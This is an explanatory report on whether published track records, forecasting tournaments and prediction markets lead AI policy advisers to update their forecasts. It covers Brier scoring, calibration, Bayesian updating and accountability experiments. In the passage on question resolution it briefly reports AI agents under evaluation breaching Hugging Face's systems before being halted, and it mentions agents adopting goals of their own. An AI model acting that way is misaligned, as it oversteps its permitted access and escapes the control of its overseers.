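# Do track records, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets make AI policy advisers update on evidence?

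## How can an AI policy adviser be held to account for a forecast?

An AI policy adviser is anyone a government consults for their judgement on artificial intelligence, whether an official, a member of an expert panel, a think-tank researcher, an academic or an employee of an AI company. Much of their advice is forecasting. An adviser who tells a minister that a risk is growing, or that a law can wait, is making a claim about what will probably happen. Advisers disagree widely about such claims, and governments seldom check the advice against what happened. An accountability mechanism leads an adviser to expect to have to justify a judgement or be scored on it. The main candidates are published track records, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets.

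### Who advises governments on AI

Several governments now have a technical body for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science and technology department, has studied the capabilities and risks of advanced models since November 2023. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the start of 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information, the Trump administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

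There are also panels of outside scientists. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its annual reports inform policy without prescribing it, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The European Union has two bodies attached to its AI Act, the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel. The Advisory Forum met for the second time on 16 November 2026 (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*), and the Scientific Panel held its second regular meeting a week later (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

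*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank RAND, reviews how people forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can). It addresses much of its advice to the US executive branch and Congress. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, including some of the advice, under human direction and checking.

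Political leaders also consult the heads of AI companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November. He asked how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should be doing.

### Why the advice is hard to check

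The day after those conversations, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a letter, and he read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believed, though with much uncertainty, that unless the world changes course, AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". That may be exactly what the institute's staff know, but almost no later event could count against it. It has no date or probability, "could" remains true if nothing happens, and the forecast no longer applies if governments change course. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came closer to a checkable claim, with an event and a deadline, when it told the country to be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.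 But that advice makes sense whether the chance of an attack is 5% or 60%, and the centre did not say how likely it thought one was.

Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who studies forecasting, attributes vague forecasts partly to incentives. He said at a conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Eminent experts have little reason to give a number instead, because the best they can do against lesser-known rivals is tie, and they lose standing if they are wrong.

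Advisers are harder to hold to account for forecasts about the distant future. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the survey asked instead about the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. A minister who acts on either answer will have left office before anyone can check it. The two questions sound alike, yet the answers are 69 years apart, so advisers who seem to contradict each other may be forecasting different things. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has passed, as the UN panel warned in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026.

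Amodei and Hassabis also have an interest in policy, because they run companies whose fortunes depend on what governments decide. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make developers hand over their models, so it depends on the goodwill of the firms it assesses. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has examined. Political pressure is a separate worry. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, argues that governments want assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. These interests and pressures do not make a forecast wrong, but they make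 it hard for an outsider to tell whether it is sincere or merely convenient. Part of the appeal of scoring is that it does not require anyone to judge the forecaster's sincerity.

### From an opinion to a score

Every mechanism needs a question that someone can later answer. Question resolution is the ruling on whether the event happened, under rules written beforehand. These rules are easy to write for a benchmark score by a given date, but not for the outcomes that worry governments most. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before people halted the incident. Whether that counts as loss of control depends on how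 the referee interprets "reliably". A question writer has to settle such cases in advance, and each decision makes the question narrower than the original worry. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this narrowing makes prediction markets' dates for AGI earlier than those in expert surveys, since a narrower definition is easier to meet.

A track record is a dated list of someone's checkable forecasts with their outcomes and scores. For example, an adviser publishes a forecast that an event has a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027, then adds the result when the date arrives. Publishing it makes the opinion scoreable because the adviser can no longer reword it. Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, keeps something close to a track record. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) describes making predictions each year and grading them later. He mentions two that came true,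 that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm and that an open-source model would overtake OpenAI's o1. But a forecaster who both picks the questions and grades the forecasts can look good by choosing easy questions, and nobody can fairly compare two such lists.

In a forecasting tournament, everyone gives probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers rank them by accuracy. The organisers, rather than the contestants, write the questions and rule on the answers. Tetlock used tournaments, including one funded by US intelligence, to find "superforecasters", his term for people with top accuracy in earlier contests. Many tournaments are prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. If three advisers say 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30% and the median is 20%. More elaborate formulas give extra weight to people with better past scores.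 The official gets both a ranking of individuals and a combined forecast. Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes such combined forecasts, and its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026.

A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays £1 and sells for 30p, traders read the price as a probability of about 30%. An adviser who thinks the real chance is 40% can buy at 30p and expect to make an average of 10p a contract. Someone who thinks it is 20% can expect to profit by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price comes to reflect what people will back with money, and each trader's score is a profit or a loss. An official can learn little from the market about any named adviser unless that adviser trades openly. Markets also suit near events better than distant ones, because traders'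 money is locked up until the question resolves.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for a stated probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An adviser who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

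The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. For example, an adviser who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening gets the best expected score by forecasting 70%.

- Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

An adviser who believes the probability is 0.7 but hedges down to 0.5 also has an expected score of 0.25. In general, for a belief *q* and a report *r*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)². The adviser's choice of report affects only the squared term, which is zero when *r* equals *q*. The squaring is essential because if the score were the plain gap between probability and outcome, the honest adviser would expect 0.42 and one who claimed to be certain would expect 0.30, a better score because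 lower is better.

An adviser who reports honest probabilities scores better on average, but not on every question. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. An adviser who inflates this to 90% outscores one who reports 70% whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. Over ten independent questions of this kind, the exaggerator still finishes ahead about 15% of the time and ties another 23%. A score based on three or four resolved forecasts about AI is therefore very weak evidence about the person who made them.

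Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Checking it means sorting forecasts by the number the adviser gave. Here is an invented adviser with 100 resolved forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 90% | 20 | 13 | 65% |

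The adviser's low probabilities are well calibrated, but the high ones are overconfident. A minister who hears "90%" from this person should treat it as nearer two in three. However, because 35 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered 35% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated but no help with any question. That person's Brier score would be about 0.23, against 0.19 for the overconfident adviser in the table. The adviser does better by telling likely events from unlikely ones, an ability that forecasters call resolution (unrelated to question resolution). Tetlock names calibration and resolution as the two properties that good forecasting depends on.

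### How far an adviser should move

Scores measure a forecast's accuracy after the outcome is known. Updating happens before then, when an adviser changes a stated probability in response to new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that fits the evidence. Suppose an adviser puts a 10% chance on some risk being real, and then a test produces a result that is four times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by four gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The adviser would be ignoring the evidence by staying at 10% and overreacting by jumping to 80%.

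The same rule applies when the result does not appear. Suppose the test would give that result 80% of the time if the risk is real and 20% of the time if not. An adviser who starts at 10% should then drop to about 3% if the result does not appear. People who raise their estimates after bad news but don't lower them after good news are not following this rule.

An adviser using Bayes' rule must still judge how much more likely the evidence would be if a risk were real. After the Hugging Face breach, the UN panel's default interpretation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and its more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. An adviser who thinks careless security explains the whole episode will consider it about equally likely whether or not the deeper risk is real, and can reasonably leave their forecast unchanged. One who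 thinks such behaviour would be rare without the deeper risk should change their forecast substantially. Observers can't distinguish a stubborn adviser from one who honestly finds the evidence weak unless both wrote down beforehand what they would expect to see.

### Four steps

For a mechanism to improve both the advice and its use, all of the following have to hold:

1. The adviser makes a checkable claim.
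2. Someone scores it.
3. The adviser updates.
4. The official gives the advice a different weight.

A tournament can rank forecasters very well without changing the opinions of those who score badly. Their response may depend on whether they are judged on the result (outcome accountability) or on the quality of their reasoning (process accountability). People also revise their forecasts without being scored. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and Sarma and colleagues call revisions like his healthy. But no forecast of AGI's arrival had yet reached its target date, so his revision is not evidence that scoring leads people to update.

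Officials already give weight to advice that nobody can score. On 30 November, the day after the date on the AI Security Institute's letter, Burnham cited its warning and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Officials can also have a sound forecast and no use for it. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments have underused forecasts partly because a minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would reduce that to 10%.

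## Does being held to account make people change their minds?

Psychologists have tested since the 1980s whether people think differently when they expect to have to justify themselves. The effect depends heavily on who will ask for the justification and when people learn they will have to give it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability could reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. Hall (2015), reviewing later work, describes an experiment in which accountability made a bias worse by leading people to rely more on age stereotypes.

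### When accountability makes people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people become more self-critical only when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reached a judgement than about the judgement itself. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people must respect the audience too, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

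His explanation is that thinking takes effort and that people want the approval of those they answer to. If they know what the audience believes, the easiest way to win approval is to agree. If they don't know, they try to anticipate a critic's objections and find some of the weaknesses in their own view. People who have already committed themselves can instead put the effort into defending what they said.

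AI policy advisers rarely meet these conditions. Anyone who briefs Andy Burnham now knows that he takes the AI Security Institute's warning seriously, because he has cited it in public. Many outside experts were invited because they had already published a strong opinion. Such advisers may respond to accountability by agreeing with the minister or by finding better arguments for an old view, and neither is updating on evidence. Officials also cannot easily tell whether an adviser who moves towards the minister's position has really changed their mind.

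Most of the early experiments used students, but professionals also adjust what they say to suit their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable. But *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter written for a US National Academies study of intelligence analysis, cites two experiments in which accountability improved the calibration of people's probability estimates.

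### Judging the result or judging the reasoning

For a long time, researchers mostly favoured process accountability. In laboratory studies, people who expected to be judged on results tended to become anxious, think less carefully and stick with failing choices. But these experiments usually lasted one session, so participants had no time to learn from their results. The researchers also already knew the right answers, whereas in geopolitical forecasting nobody knows the answer in advance or has a reliable method for finding it.

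The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, ran a much longer test between August 2014 and June 2015. It used a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The experiment had 1,850 participants and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. In the main comparison, the team randomly assigned people to outcome accountability, process accountability or an equal mix of the two. All three groups first took the same 90-minute course in forecasting.

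People in the outcome group received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month. The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and opening links to news stories. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated participants' written reasons without seeing the accompanying probabilities. The mixed group received both kinds of score.

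The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages. Brier scores in this tournament add up the error on every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5, instead of the 0.25 they would get if only one answer were scored.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a written explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
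|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Equal mix | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The gap between the outcome and process groups was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. It was less consistent for individuals than for group averages, because individuals differed in their Brier scores but not on a second measure of accuracy. On questions from early in the season, individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate, and the outcome group pulled ahead later. The outcome group's average forecast also improved relative to the process group's between the opening and closing of each question, as news came in. These patterns in timing are about the closest the experiment comes to showing that scoring people on results improves updating.

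The researchers think people judged on results felt freer to drop methods that weren't working. People who reported using the guidelines were more accurate in all three groups, so the guidelines themselves do not seem to have been the problem.

The average forecast in a comparison group with no accountability scored 0.41, much worse than the outcome group's 0.28. But the researchers recruited the comparison group differently and gave it neither training nor feedback. Training probably explains little of the gap, because people scored on outcomes did about equally well with or without it. The differences in recruitment and feedback could still explain much of the gap. Without feedback, the comparison group lacked information about how its forecasts turned out, as well as the pressure of accountability.

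This experiment adds a condition to the 1999 review rather than overturning it. Outcome accountability helped when people got about three results a month for ten months. An adviser forecasting AI's effects in the 2030s gets almost none, and so remains in a position much like the tournament's early weeks, when the two groups were about equally accurate. In that case a government loses little accuracy by judging the adviser's reasoning instead of the outcomes.

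Holding advisers to account for their process may also produce explanations that change more minds. Readers revised their forecasts more often after seeing reasons from the process group, and 85% of all revisions brought the reader closer to the truth. But the average improvement per revision was the same whichever group had written the explanation, so the process group's explanations were more persuasive but no better as guidance. The readers were trained forecasters, and a minister might be worse at judging when an explanation should change their mind.

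*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports a series of studies in which accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks that were politically charged or involved a lot of chance, and sometimes made it worse. This is another reason for caution, because advice on AI risk often has both features.

### How experts explained away failed forecasts

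For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made a living from commenting or advising on politics and economics. In 1988, for example, he asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether the country would still exist in 1993. Many of the 284 had good reason to reconsider. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events they were 90% confident about happened around 70% of the time. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* reports that, overall, experts who were at least 80% certain of a forecast were right only 45% of the time.

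When Tetlock went back to the experts who had been wrong, they had kept nearly as much confidence in their theories as those who had been right. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) says two of their standard defences are that the predicted event almost happened, which Tetlock calls the close-call counterfactual, and that it will still happen, just later than predicted. Some also said that politics is too unpredictable for a miss to mean much, although they had given high probabilities beforehand.

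Any of these excuses can be true. The hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 might have succeeded, and some of the specialists argued that it could have saved Soviet communism. But the experts showed their bias by using the argument selectively. Those who had been right very rarely conceded that they had almost been wrong, though a close call should count against a lucky forecast as much as it excuses an unlucky one.

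Tetlock could also measure how much the experts should have changed their minds. Before the events, he asked some of them how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was. Suppose an adviser is 80% confident in a theory. She says an event has a 90% chance of happening if the theory is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. If the event does not happen, her confidence should fall to about 36% under Bayes' rule. If she says afterwards that it nearly happened, she is in effect claiming that her theory never made its not happening that surprising. If she now thinks the event was equally likely whether or not her theory is right, she has no reason to change her confidence at all.

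Tetlock divided his experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that foxes surprised by an outcome changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required. Hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. The adviser in the example would end up at about 54% if she updated like a typical fox and 72% if she updated like a typical hedgehog.

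These experts took part anonymously, so they had no public reputation to protect. A published track record would make mistakes harder to admit, and might make the excuses more common. Clear resolution rules help only partly, because they settle whether the event happened by the deadline but not how much a missed forecast should count against the theory behind it. A person who forecast AGI by 2027 and now says 2030 might be updating properly or using the timing defence. It would help to know whether they have also become less confident in the reasoning that produced the first date.

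Judging advisers on process does not remove the problem, because it may draw more attention to near misses. In an experiment in Markman and Tetlock's *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, participants who had to account for how they made decisions distinguished more sharply between a clear loss and a near-win, and between a clear win and a near-loss, than participants judged only on results. They were even-handed about near misses in a way that Tetlock's experts were not, but they had no career's worth of theory to defend.

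### Small, frequent revisions

The best forecasters in the IARPA tournament behaved very differently from Tetlock's hedgehogs. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 participants who worked alone on 481 questions over four years and could revise their forecasts whenever they liked. On average, they made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and the average revision moved the probability by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, once they had earned the title and were working in teams, made about five forecasts per question, and their average revision was 11 points.

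The researchers sorted people by how often and how much they revised their forecasts on one set of questions, then checked their accuracy on a different set. People who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.29 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

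Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that advisers should move in small steps. People who made small revisions did better mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been 30% smaller, accuracy fell and Brier scores rose by up to 4%. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved scores by only 0.3%. That suggests people underreacted slightly, although a separate test found that most people's forecasts fluctuated more than they should have.

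Frequent revision seems to have a different cause. People who revised often logged in more, followed more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. They were no more accurate than others at the start of a question but clearly more accurate by the end, so the revisions themselves probably helped.

Officials can see how an AI policy adviser revises a forecast long before they can score it. In the tournament, past accuracy predicted future accuracy much better than updating habits did, but it is not available for a forecast about 2040. An official could at least ask how an adviser's probability has changed over the past two years, and why. But the tournament's questions were mostly about events that develop gradually. Atanasov and colleagues note that the link between updating habits and accuracy may not hold where information arrives in a few large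 pieces, as it does in drug trials. If a decisive test result came out about an AI system, a good adviser might change a probability by 40 percentage points in a day.

### Choosing good updaters or changing people

A tournament can improve a government's advice without changing anyone's mind, if officials listen more to the people who score well. Much of the evidence from tournaments supports this kind of selection. In Atanasov and colleagues' data, how often forecasters revised on one half of the questions correlated at 0.98 with how often they revised on the other half. The same correlation was 0.79 for the size of revisions and 0.75 for accuracy. The best forecasters profiled in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) had some fairly stable qualities, such as inductive reasoning and cognitive flexibility, but they also treated forecasting as a skill to practise.

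Researchers assigned training at random, so they could test whether it changed how people forecast. In four years of tournaments, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a course lasting less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, and to combine evidence from several sources. In Atanasov and colleagues' data, trained people made revisions that were 12% smaller than untrained people's. They also revised about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Training has modest effects, smaller than the differences between people. Chang and colleagues also found a large contribution from practice, but people who practise more may differ in other ways from those who don't.

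This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of being scored, because all the forecasters, trained and untrained, received scores. The comparison of outcome and process accountability comes closest, but it compares two kinds of accountability with each other rather than with none.

Showing people what others think does not seem to reliably improve their updating either. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, analysed an experiment with 518 members of the public who forecast trends such as carbon dioxide levels and poverty. After giving their own forecasts, they saw forecasts and reasons from five supposed teammates, which the researchers had adapted from experts' answers. Some saw teammates who largely agreed with each other, and others saw a range of views. Those shown agreement revised more often, but neither group became more accurate.

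People may have read agreement as evidence, or they may just have been conforming. *Predicting progress*, a report on a three-year tournament of the same kind with 520 people, also found no benefit from seeing diverse forecasts. People who more readily recognised the limits of their knowledge revised more often and were more accurate, but this too may mostly reflect traits they already had. The members of an expert panel on AI could likewise converge without learning anything.

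### Do tournaments moderate political views?

In one experiment, Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament on US politics and randomly assigned some of them to a control group that made no forecasts. Harford (2018) reports in *Why good forecasters become better people* that the forecasters ended with more moderate views on a range of policies and were less inclined to think of the other side as extremists. Random assignment makes this better evidence that people changed than any ranking of forecasters.

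The study does not yet show that scores make people update. The control group did not forecast at all, so the effect could have come from the scores or from thinking hard about the questions. Harford points out that asking people to explain how a policy works also tends to moderate their views, with no scoring involved. In the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), Mellers and her colleagues list tournaments among several exercises that make people humbler about what they know. Another is answering to an audience whose views are hard to guess, which was Lerner and Tetlock's first condition.

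Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the research project and sells forecasting services to organisations, includes the result on its website and notes that the attitudes were self-reported. More moderate attitudes are also not necessarily better. If the evidence strongly supported one side of a dispute about AI, an adviser who moved from that side to the middle would be moving away from the evidence. Moderation is welcome in a panel that has to work together, but we can't count it as updating without knowing which view the evidence supported.

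### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

Few experiments have tested how public records affect people in office. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran one before the November 2012 elections, with nearly 1,200 state legislators in nine US states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact was active. They sent a randomly chosen group letters warning that a bad rating from fact-checkers could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. A second group got letters that mentioned only a study of political accuracy, and a third got no letters.

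Nyhan and Reifler (2015) reported that about 1% of the legislators who were sent warning letters later received a negative rating or had their accuracy publicly questioned, compared with nearly 3% of the others. That is a large relative drop, and because the letters were assigned at random, it is reasonable to credit them. But fact-checkers rarely look at state legislators, so the result rests on a couple of dozen people.

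The letters affected what politicians said, but nobody measured what they believed. A legislator can avoid a bad rating by checking a claim first or by not making it. The experiment also concerned statements that someone could check straight away. Advisers who are warned that their AI forecasts will be scored in five years have a much weaker reason to be careful, and can more easily protect themselves by saying that something "could" happen.

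### Economic forecasters who publish their errors

Among official bodies, economic forecasters have been publishing their mistakes the longest. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the forecasts behind the government's budgets. The law requires it to assess their accuracy at least once a year, and since 2011 it has done so in public evaluation reports. The reports distinguish errors caused by later policy changes from errors about the economy. This matters because a forecast that assumes current policy can be wrong simply because ministers changed course. Any assessment of the AI Security Institute's conditional warning to Burnham would need to account for policy changes in the same way.

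The OBR has been slow to update its productivity forecasts even though it publishes its errors. After the 2008 financial crisis, it repeatedly forecast that productivity growth would recover to near its old rate. When growth kept falling short, the OBR kept postponing the recovery, in effect treating its mistake as one of timing. In its October 2017 evaluation report, it said it expected to cut its forecast significantly. The next month it lowered its forecast for productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. In November 2025 it cut its assumption again, from 1.3% to 1%.

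The 2017 report set out the pattern of errors just before the OBR changed its forecast, but we cannot tell whether publication caused the change. The OBR's economists would have seen the same disappointing figures even if they had never published an evaluation, and other forecasters were also revising their views of productivity. We cannot observe what the OBR would have done if it had kept its errors private. Publication did clearly let outsiders see the pattern and ask about it.

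The Bank of England has published inflation forecasts as ranges of probability since 1996, so anyone could compare them with what happened. In May 2021 it expected inflation to reach about 2.5% at the end of that year and then fall back. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank then commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who reported in April 2024. He found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, but that other central banks and forecasters had done about as badly when faced with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. He was more critical of the Bank's methods, finding that its software was badly out of date and that staff were using their own judgement to make up for weaknesses in its main economic model.

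Bernanke made twelve recommendations, including that the Bank study its past errors more systematically and publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast. The Bank committed to acting on all of them, and by 2025 its regular reports included such scenarios. It is too early to know whether these procedural changes have improved the forecasts. The changes are also hard to credit to open publication, because the Bank had already been publishing its forecasts for more than 25 years. David Stockton, another former Federal Reserve official, had urged the Bank in 2012 to learn more from its forecast errors. The worst inflation in four decades and the criticism that followed are the more likely cause of the changes, though critics would have had less evidence without published forecasts.

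## Did the intelligence agencies' forecasting programmes beat ordinary analysis?

A government deciding whether to score its advisers would want to know if scored forecasts are better than the advice it already gets. Most of the evidence comes from US intelligence agencies, which paid for two large forecasting programmes between 2010 and 2020, a public tournament for volunteers and a prediction market on a classified network. The tournament showed that some forecasting methods are clearly better than others. It is much less clear that either programme beat ordinary intelligence analysis, partly because there were so few scores for ordinary analysis to compare with. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that the US intelligence community does not systematically assess the accuracy of its own estimates.

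### The ACE tournament

Five research groups competed in IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which ran from 2010 to 2015. Each group recruited its own forecasters and devised its own way of combining their answers, and IARPA scored them all by the same measure. The Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and Tetlock, won. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, say the project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other four groups.

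*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes two years of the contest, from September 2011 to April 2013. More than 2,000 people took part in the first year. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and most were American men. Over the two years, participants gave probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The project paid the same fee to everyone who answered enough questions, so accuracy earned a place on a leader board but no extra money.

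The researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions so they could measure the effects of training and teamwork separately. The better of two training courses took about 45 minutes and taught probabilistic reasoning. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. They also received extra instruction in how to work as a team, which may explain some of the benefit of teamwork.

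The researchers took the 60 best performers from the first year, about 2% of the total, and put them in five teams of twelve, so superforecaster status was not randomly assigned. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, on the tournament's 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
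| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Midway through the time a question was open, training reduced error by about 8% compared with untrained people working alone, teamwork reduced it by about 18%, and the two together reduced it by 28%. Superforecasters had about half the error of untrained people working alone. Untrained individuals in a question's last week did about as well as superforecasters in its first, because the answer had become easier to see.

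The superforecasters' lead has several possible causes. They had already shown skill, but they also worked alongside other excellent forecasters and put in far more effort, making nearly eight forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made fewer than two. The researchers put all 60 into elite teams, so nobody knows how well they would have done otherwise. If they had mostly been lucky, their results would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they did not.

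In the first year, the researchers also had some people work alone but see how everyone else's forecasts were distributed. These people were more accurate than those who worked alone without this information, but less accurate than teams. Chen's later experiment, which showed people the views of five supposed teammates, found no such benefit, perhaps because real forecasts from a large crowd carry more information than five adapted ones.

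Forecasters using good methods could still be surprised. On 1 September 2011, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, about the rate at which such deadly clashes had occurred, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, so an official who judged the project by this question alone would have picked the wrong forecasters.

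### Weighting and extremizing

The project then had to turn thousands of individual forecasts into one. Its best formula gave more weight to some forecasters than to others, discounted older forecasts and "extremized" the result by pushing it towards 0% or 100%.

The case for extremizing rests on people knowing different things. Suppose three people each start at 50%, each learn one fact that the other two don't know, and each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%. But if the facts are independent, someone who knew all three could use Bayes' rule to multiply the three odds of 7 to 3, which gives a probability of about 93%. The average is too close to 50% because it reflects the weight of only one fact.

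One common formula raises the odds to a power *a*. If the average forecast is *f*, the extremized forecast is *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ). With *a* at 2.2, a forecast of 70% becomes 87%, 30% becomes 13%, and 50% stays the same. The right value of *a* depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If all three people in the example had learned the same fact, 70% would already be the right answer, and extremizing it would make the forecast overconfident. Members of an expert panel on AI often read the same papers and test results, so a government would need a good number of resolved forecasts from that panel before choosing a value.

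The formula used to combine forecasts can make a big difference, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from the consultancy Arb Research. In the tournament's third year, the plain average of the project's forecasts was notably less accurate than the intelligence agencies' classified market. The project's best formula, applied to a selection of the same forecasters, was about a third more accurate than that market. Superforecasters seem to gain much less. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that formulas have not generally improved superforecasters' accuracy by a significant amount, perhaps because the superforecasters have already shared what they know and updated their forecasts.

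IARPA later ran a programme that combined human forecasters with machine models. It ended in May 2020, and IARPA reports a 10% gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline.

### The classified market

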